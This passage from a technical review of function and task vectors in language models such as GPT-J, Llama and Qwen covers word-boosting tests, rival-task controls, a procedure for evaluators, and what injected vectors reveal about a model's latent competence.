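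To test this, they built new vectors that boost the same words. Let D(v) be the probabilities obtained by converting v into tokens, and let Q_k be the original vector's probabilities restricted to its top k tokens. The new vector is

v̂_k = argmin_v CE(Q_k, D(v))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The match was nearly perfect in every case. These are GPT-J's accuracies on queries without demonstrations:

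| Task | Original vector | Matching the top 100 tokens | Matching all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Boosting the top 100 words was close to useless on antonyms, compared with the 5.5% that GPT-J averages on these tasks with no vector. The exception is the capitals task, where a push toward the names of capitals seems to be enough for the model to find the right one much of the time, although the results varied widely between runs.

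The last column looks like a partial success for word boosting, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a vector that matches the probabilities of all the tokens probably can't differ much from the original, except in length.

The words that became more likely after injection also depended on the query. For South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log probability of " Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. The log probability of "London" rose by only 1.3, making it about 4 times as likely, although it was among the top words when Todd and colleagues decoded the vector itself. After " Pret", the largest increases were for the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, so the vector made South African cities more likely, not only capitals.

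### Why a fixed offset can't give antonyms

Another simple explanation comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. In some embedding spaces, adding the same vector to many words changes them all in the same way, for example from a country to its capital. Todd and colleagues show that this can't work for antonyms. If w is the embedding of "big" and w′ is that of "small", the offset v would have to satisfy

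w + v = w′  and  w′ + v = w

Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and the two words have the same embedding.

Allowing approximate matches doesn't help. Write d = w′ − w. For w + v to be closer to "small" than to "big", v·d must be greater than ‖d‖²/2. For w′ + v to be closer to "big" than to "small", v·d must be less than −‖d‖²/2. No vector does both. (The rank-one limit on task vectors is a separate argument about matrices, and it allows some antonyms.)

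The 48.2% accuracy on antonyms doesn't rule out a fixed offset, because an offset that worked in only one direction could still get half of the words right. Cycles are better evidence. Todd and colleagues extracted a "next item" vector from a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers. With it, GPT-J, which otherwise repeated the query, answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Adding a fixed offset v seven times would have to lead back to the same day, so 7v = 0, which is only possible if v is zero.

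They also point to the sharp drop in accuracy when the vector is inserted at a late layer. A vector that only raised the scores of certain words should work just as well there, so the middle layers must do part of the task. Some of the drop could also come from hidden states growing across layers, a suspected problem in Gemma 3.

These tests would not have exposed the problem with the month vectors. "Next item" and "previous item" are real tasks that depend on the query and on later layers, so a vector for either would pass.

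Decoding a vector into words isn't a reliable way to identify its task either. Nadaf found that vectors with over 0.90 accuracy on plurals, the past tense and Spanish translation decoded into fragments such as "deo" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task. By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that vectors that steer a model toward a concept worked better the more strongly they decoded to the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The results may differ because boosting one word is enough to bring up a concept, while an antonym task needs a different word for every query.

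### The same task in another format

A vector may also carry details of the prompts it came from along with the intended task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, using seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and cause-and-effect. They wrote each relation as English word pairs, as French or Spanish word pairs, and as multiple-choice questions.

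They selected attention heads in two ways. The first was the usual method of measuring each head's causal effect, here averaged over all the formats. For the second, they recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts and measured how similar the outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were alike for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the high-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

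In each of the four models, the two methods' lists of top 20 heads had between zero and four heads in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same relation had a similarity close to 0 when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

To see what this does to the answers, they gave the model three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French pairs, then a query such as "salty". Without a vector, it usually translated the word. This table shows the token whose probability rose most after they added an antonym vector:

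| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French pairs | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", so the function vector from French pairs carried the idea of an opposite along with the language. Anyone who accepted only "sweet" would have counted this output as a failure. The multiple-choice vector mainly reproduced the bracket that opens each answer in its source prompts.

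Concept vectors had almost no effect on queries without demonstrations, so they are not a replacement. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests. The attention heads they come from may still contribute to the model's accuracy. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* studied 17 models solving abstract pattern puzzles and removed heads in order of their function-vector or concept scores. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads, and removing concept heads lowered it by up to 20.7 points more.

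Smaller changes of format reduce accuracy less. Nadaf moved vectors between eight phrasings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 with both the original and new phrasings, while accuracy on Spanish translation fell from 0.83 to 0.66. But every phrasing named the task, so the vector needed to add less information than it would on a bare query.

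A vector that works in a new format is good evidence that it carries more than the layout of the prompts it came from. Failure is harder to interpret. When Opiełka and colleagues copied the outputs of single heads between formats, some function-vector heads still helped. The best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 going from multiple choice to English pairs, but by only 0.02 in the other direction.

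### Vectors from the wrong task

Suppose a past-tense vector improves answers on past-tense queries. If a translation vector of the same size improves those answers as much, the improvement isn't evidence that the past-tense vector encodes the past tense.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this comparison on shuffled-label prompts. They measured how far each vector favored the correct answer over a particular wrong one, on a scale where 1 is the effect of copying in the hidden states from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

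| Vector added | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| A random vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

On Llama, only the vector for the intended task helped. On Qwen, the vector for the wrong task helped at least as much, and the random vector also had some effect. Without these comparisons, the intended vector would have appeared to carry the task in both models.

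The comparison covers one task per model, so it doesn't show that Qwen models are less selective in general. Shih and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by 15 for Qwen and by 10 for Llama, making them 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the hidden states for correct and shuffled prompts. One possible explanation for the Qwen result is that adding any large, structured vector weakens the influence of the misleading demonstrations.

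A closely related task is a stricter control than an unrelated one. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads whose outputs decode to a description of the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average outputs from prompts about capitals made the model name a country's capital. Outputs of the same heads from prompts about currencies did not, although the two tasks share some of these heads.

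Evaluators can also keep the real vectors and shuffle which task each one belongs to. The month study used both shuffled and random vectors to set a threshold for how high a score could be by chance. The random vectors put the threshold about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another. Real vectors share a lot of structure that random ones lack. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) used a similar control. In one experiment, steering with correctly assigned vectors reduced the divergence from the intended predictions from 0.23 to 0.06. When the vectors were rotated or assigned to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20.

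### A procedure for evaluators

The most useful step comes before extraction. The evaluator names a rival task, meaning a simpler or more familiar one that would often give the same answers, and finds queries that separate the two:

| Intended task | Rival task | Queries that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Its largest city | Australia, Brazil, Turkey |
| Past tense | Past participle | go, see, take |
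| Plural | Add "s" | child, mouse, tooth |
| Move k months forward | Name a neighboring month | Any month, with k from 2 to 10 |

The checks can then run in this order:

1. **Write varied demonstrations that rule out the rival.** "France → Paris" fits both tasks in the first row, and "Australia → Canberra" fits only one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared the two kinds of demonstration on models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Those that identified the rule gave higher accuracy, and the advantage generally grew with more demonstrations. The number of distinct inputs per prompt belongs in the report, because high few-shot accuracy doesn't guarantee variety, as the months showed.
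2. **Inject the vector into held-out queries and score each subtask separately.** For months, that means one accuracy for each k. At least one new prompt format should be included, with answers in another language or layout recorded separately.
3. **Repeat the run with other vectors.** These should include vectors for related tasks, scaled to the same length, and the real vectors with their task labels shuffled. The intended vector should clearly beat both.
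4. **Compute the margin over the rival task**, using only the n queries on which the two tasks have different answers. If p is the share of intended answers and r is the share of rival answers, then

   margin = p − r

   SE = √( (p + r − (p − r)²) / n )

With p = 0.60, r = 0.20 and n = 100, the margin is 0.40 ± 0.08.
5. **Counting the wrong answers by type** tells you more than scoring format and correctness separately, because it can reveal a rival that nobody anticipated. The types are rival answers, copies of the query, answers of the right kind but for another input, and everything else. The researchers in the month study devised their margin only after reading the outputs.

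## What recovered accuracy shows about latent competence

Latent competence is ability stored in a model's weights that a given test fails to bring out. Function vectors and task vectors seem to reveal it, by this argument:

1. The model fails on the bare query.
2. It succeeds when a researcher injects a fixed vector, the same one for every query.
3. The vector doesn't contain the answers to the test queries.
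4. Therefore the weights already held the ability, and the bare query lacked only information about which task to perform.

If answering a prompt involves inferring the task and then performing it, a wrong answer can come from either step. Let c be the model's accuracy once the task is settled, and π the weight that the prompt gives to the intended task. If no other task produces the right answer, then

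A = πc

Because π can't exceed 1, any measured accuracy A is a lower bound on c. In Hendel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-J got 43% of antonyms right on the bare query and 78% with demonstrations. So c is at least 0.78, and π for the antonym task on the bare query was at most 0.43/0.78, or 0.55. According to the argument, injecting the vector increases π and doesn't change c.

If so, a blend of two vectors, v₁ and v₂, should divide the probability between two tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, with tasks such as copying the first or second of two numbers. They injected λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂ and varied λ from 0 to 1. The model gave both answers some probability, and changing λ shifted probability from one to the other. But the blends also produced more irrelevant output than prompts with mixed demonstrations did, so the vectors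 changed more than the balance between the two tasks.

### Could the vector contain the answers?

A vector is large enough to hold many answers. At 16 bits per number, a GPT-J vector can hold 65,536 bits, while a list of the opposites of all 2,398 words in Todd and colleagues' antonym set would take only about 27,000 bits.

The better reason to accept the premise is the vector's source. If the prompts used to make the vector don't include the test words, the opposites of those words could have entered the vector only from the model's weights. So even if the vector did contain "small" as the opposite of "big", that would be evidence that the model already had this information.

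Demonstrations can contribute more when they reveal a rule that determines the test answers. In the regression experiments by Yang, Lin and colleagues, the output was w·x, where w was a list of six numbers that changed from prompt to prompt. The model's weights can't have stored every possible w, so the vector may have contained an estimate of the w used in that prompt.

The possible values of w fell into six groups, which allows a rough check. The error of about 1.2 without task information is consistent with a standard deviation of 1/4 around each group's center. If so, identifying only the group would reduce the error to 6 × (1/4)² = 0.375. Injecting the vector reduced it to about 0.25, so the vector probably contained somewhat more information than which group w belonged to. In a case like this, the weights hold a general method, and the demonstrations supply part of the particular function.

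### Patterns made of arbitrary words

The ABA and ABB patterns test the argument on arbitrary words, so the model can't have memorized the answers. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel distinguished attention heads that work out the rule from heads that retrieve the item to repeat. Wessel then disabled each group in Gemma 2 2B while injecting a function vector into queries without demonstrations.

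| Heads disabled during injection | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% |
| Seven that pass on the rule | 65% | 89% |
| Nine that retrieve the item | 13% | 29% |

The vector replaced the heads that pass on the rule, fully for ABB and partly for ABA, but it couldn't replace the heads that carry out the rule. We would expect this if the vector supplies the task and the model's weights perform it.

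With one demonstration, Gemma 2 2B completed only 17% of ABA patterns correctly, but largely the same heads mattered as with ten demonstrations. The effects of individual heads grew by up to eight times between one and ten demonstrations. Copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a ten-shot run into a query without demonstrations raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 56%. Part of that gain could come from information about the query, since both prompts ended in the same words. The function vector avoids this problem because Wessel averaged it over many prompts and tested it on others.

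These findings cover only one family of simple tasks, which end in copying a word. Wessel found similar growth in the heads' effects on letter-string analogies, but left open whether this growth extends to richer reasoning.

### A bare query never states the task

One objection is that failing on "big →" is almost no evidence about ability, since a low π in the formula is enough to explain the failure, whatever the value of c. A query with an instruction is a fairer test.

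This objection is decisive for many models. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did as well with a good written instruction as with ten demonstrations, so researchers don't need a vector to find out what it can do on such tasks.

But Llama 2 7B did clearly worse with instructions than with demonstrations, so an evaluator who tried only instructions would have underestimated it. A vector could be informative in such a case if it produced higher accuracy than instructions did on the same queries.

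### Few-shot prompting had already shown the ability

Researchers extract function vectors and task vectors from few-shot prompts, and Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly. The model's few-shot accuracy is therefore already a lower bound on its latent competence. The vector's accuracy is usually lower, so it doesn't raise that bound.

Adding an extracted vector to a prompt that already has demonstrations doesn't reliably help. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below 80% with eight demonstrations. It scored 74.8% with a function vector added to the same kind of prompt, and 56.1% with a task vector added. Dong and colleagues did find small gains, but their prompts had at most four demonstrations, so the task may have been less clear.

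An extracted vector adds evidence about how the model succeeds, because a fixed vector can work only if the model can apply the task without going back to the demonstrations for each query. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) offers some independent support, reporting that models could recognize tasks such as naming capitals even when no demonstration resembled the query.

### Composed vectors that beat ten demonstrations

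Sometimes a vector does raise the bound. Todd and colleagues built vectors for two-step tasks on lists without using any demonstrations of those tasks. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, they combined the vectors for copying the last country, naming the first country's capital and copying the first country:

v*(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

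The reasoning is that each vector may be the sum of a part s for selecting an item and a part t for changing it. In that case,

(s_last + t_copy) + (s_first + t_capital) − (s_first + t_copy) = s_last + t_capital

These are GPT-J's accuracies on all queries, including those it gets wrong with demonstrations:

| What to do with the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted function vector | Composed vector |
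|---|---|---|---|
| Name its capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalize its first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Name the company that makes it | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalize it | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Put it in the past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Make it plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Give its antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Translate it into French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The composed vector beat ten demonstrations on three of the eight tasks. On the capitals task, accuracy varied by only about 0.02 between repeated runs, which is too little to explain the result. Guessing can't explain it either, because naming the capital of a country picked at random from a list of five would be right only 20% of the time. GPT-J could therefore do this task at least 60% of the time, but with ten demonstrations it did so only about half as often.

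The vector showed that GPT-J could find the last country in a list and name its capital more often than few-shot prompting suggested. A clear instruction or better demonstrations might have shown the same thing. The vector did not reveal new knowledge of capitals, since GPT-J had already named 83% of them correctly when given one country at a time with an ordinary function vector.

The failures show that the separation into two parts is only approximate. If it were exact, the composed and extracted vectors would be identical, but their accuracies differ greatly on capitals and noticeably on French. For the past tense and plurals, composition recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. GPT-J reached about 90% on both tasks with demonstrations, so a failed composition doesn't mean that the model can't combine the two steps.

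Composition can also work with trained vectors. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones, as in "actor → actress". Adding the two vectors made Llama 3.1 8B produce French feminine nouns, as in "actor → actrice", far more accurately than few-shot prompting did. This is weaker evidence about what the model could already do, because the training used labeled examples of both component tasks.

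### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

The competence argument assumes that demonstrations mainly identify a task the model can already do. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. They contrast it with task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations. Under pure recognition, the pairing of inputs and outputs makes no difference:

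p(y | x, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x, {x_i}, {y_i})

A few film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" can be enough to indicate that the task is sentiment classification, even if some of the labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues separated the two processes on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They compared three kinds of demonstrations:

- **Correct labels** allow both recognition and learning.
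- **Random labels**, chosen from the real label set, allow only recognition.
- **Abstract labels** replace "positive" and "negative" with symbols such as 0 and 1. The researchers chose a new assignment for every prompt and removed any wording that described the task, so the model had to learn the mapping.

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations, and accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large models improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with the correct ones.

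When the labels are abstract, the weights can't specify that 1 stands for "positive" in a particular prompt. A vector that restored accuracy would have to contain that assignment, and only the ability to judge sentiment would come from the weights. Pan and colleagues caution that the line between recognizing a task and learning one isn't sharp, since a model might learn a new label by linking it to a familiar concept, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

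Later work by Wang and colleagues, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, connects task recognition more directly with function vectors. They examined why the attention heads behind these vectors attend more to demonstrations that make the task clear. Heads use vectors called keys to determine where to attend. When the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones, the preference disappeared. This preference fits the competence argument, in which demonstrations mainly identify the task.

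The balance between the two processes can also shift during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when they compete more strongly. A result from one checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) therefore may not hold for the next.

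### When the vector supplies the possible answers

On a task with only a few labels, a vector may help mainly by making the model choose one of them. Accuracy then has two parts:

accuracy = r × k

If r is the fraction of answers that are valid labels and k is the accuracy among those answers, a vector that only raises r can greatly increase overall accuracy while k stays at chance.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention*, identified separate attention heads for the two parts. Let a be a head's output and w_y the vector that the model uses to score label y. Their two scores are

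recognition score = ‖Proj(a)‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a·(w_y* − w_y′) / ‖Proj(a)‖

Proj(a) is the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, and y* is the correct label. A head with a high recognition score pushes the model toward the labels in general, while one with a high learning score pushes it toward the correct label over the others.

They removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations. Removing the recognition heads reduced r from nearly 100% to about 20%, which capped accuracy at about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced r by only about 10%.

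The researchers built vectors from these heads and added them to bare queries. Vectors from the recognition heads restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, while those from the learning heads helped less. A recognition vector mostly promotes the label set, so any accuracy above chance in choosing between the labels must have come from the model's own weights. But when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, the vectors from the learning heads received higher ratings.

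This fits Kwon and colleagues' classification tests, where function vectors helped little. The scoring counted only valid labels, so r was fixed at 1 from the start.

The objection is weaker when there are many possible answers. With the 197 countries in Todd and colleagues' set, a random capital would be right about 0.5% of the time. Even the vector that only promoted likely words reached 58%, so the model itself must have matched countries with capitals.

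*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) distinguishes choosing an answer from generating it, using two benchmarks of questions about images. Its method trains a "context" vector and a "readout" vector. Adding only the context vector made the correct answer the most probable of the possible answers more often, by 10 and 14 percentage points. But the model generated the correct answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of the prompts, because its most probable next token usually wasn't an answer. Most of the improvement appeared in the generated answers only when the readout vector was added too.

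### Removing the heads behind function vectors

Injecting a vector shows that it can make a model perform a task under artificial conditions. Researchers can test whether few-shot prompting normally depends on the attention heads the vector was computed from by removing those heads while the demonstrations are in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the effect of removing attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 others, so that the test tasks did not influence the scores. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average output across the whole collection of tasks, which eliminates information specific to the current task.

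For comparison, they also removed random heads and induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue repeated sequences. Many researchers had considered these heads the main mechanism of in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy substantially, and more than removing induction heads did. The difference generally grew with model size. Because the two kinds of heads behave somewhat similarly, they repeated the test without the overlap. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

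Few-shot prompting therefore depends on the heads that supply function vectors, at least on these short tasks. But a drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the ability was in those heads. Without them, information about the task may not reach the last token. Wessel's experiment supports this reading, because injecting a vector restored most of the accuracy lost when the heads that pass on the rule were disabled.

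Function-vector heads also can't account for all few-shot ability. In the Pythia models, they emerged around training step 16,000 of 143,000, but few-shot accuracy started to rise around step 1,000, when induction heads appeared. An early checkpoint might therefore perform a task from demonstrations without having a useful function vector for it.

### Vectors trained on labeled examples

Trained vectors often recover more accuracy than extracted ones, but training on labels may have added to what the model could already do. For example, *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports large gains from training a function vector further.

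How much a trained vector's accuracy shows about latent competence depends on whether the training labels reveal the answers to the test queries. A vector trained on the capitals of some countries can't have learned the capitals of others, so correct answers for those must come from the model's weights. But a few hundred sentiment labels can teach a vector a general rule that works on new reviews. The weights must still contain features that the rule can use, but the model may not have been able to combine them into a correct judgment without the vector.

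A useful control would be to train a vector of the same size, on the same number of examples, for a task the model almost certainly can't do. For instance, an experimenter could invent a rule that sorts words into two groups and test the vector on new words. High accuracy would show that training a vector can make a model seem to have already had an ability that it lacked.

### When a vector fails

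A vector's failure to recover accuracy is harder to interpret than its success. Gemma 3 could count colors in short lists when it had demonstrations, but vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Few-shot prompting had already shown that c in the formula was high, so either the vector failed to convey the task or it was added too late for the model to perform it.

Vectors can also fail across a whole model. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled-label prompts and recovered most of the normal few-shot accuracy in most of their models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suggest that its small attention heads may be responsible, which would make the failure a limitation of the vectors and not of the model's knowledge.

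The image experiment shows that a vector can improve the model's choice of answer with almost no visible effect on accuracy. An evaluator who looked only at generated text would have recorded 0.3% accuracy on one benchmark and missed the change. When a task has known answer options, their probabilities are also worth checking.

### What an evaluator can conclude

Provided that rival tasks can't explain the correct answers, the best lower bound on the model's ability is

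c ≥ max(A_instruction, A_few, A_vec)

The condition matters because the month vectors raised accuracy by making the model output neighboring months, so their score of 0.26 was not evidence that the model could move k months forward. Sampling error also matters because the highest of several noisy accuracy estimates tends to be too high.

If an extracted vector recovers a large share of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy on held-out queries, and vectors for other tasks don't, the model's weights probably contain most of what the task requires. The evaluator may also conclude that the model can perform the task without consulting individual demonstrations. This result doesn't show that the model was concealing the ability on the bare query, because that query never stated the task. If a written instruction works equally well, the vector doesn't change the estimate of what the model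 can do. If the vector was trained, the evaluator also needs to rule out that the information about how to do the task came from the training labels.

If few-shot accuracy is high, the model has the ability even when the vector recovers only a small share of that accuracy. The small share then reflects the choice of vector, layer or injection position. If accuracy is low with demonstrations, instructions and vectors alike, the evaluator has found no evidence of the ability, but this doesn't prove it is absent, since other prompts or further training might still bring it out.

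Only accuracy above few-shot prompting raises the estimate of ability beyond what demonstrations had established. Before relying on such a result, the evaluator should repeat it on new queries, with the layer and strength already fixed, and compare it with longer prompts and a clear instruction. If the vector still does better, the few-shot score understated what the model can do, and scores on similar tasks may be too low as well. GPT-J's 0.32 on the capital of the last country is an example. But the size of the underestimate on one task doesn't predict its size on another. The same method of composition scored only 0.06 on French translation, compared with 0.45 with demonstrations.
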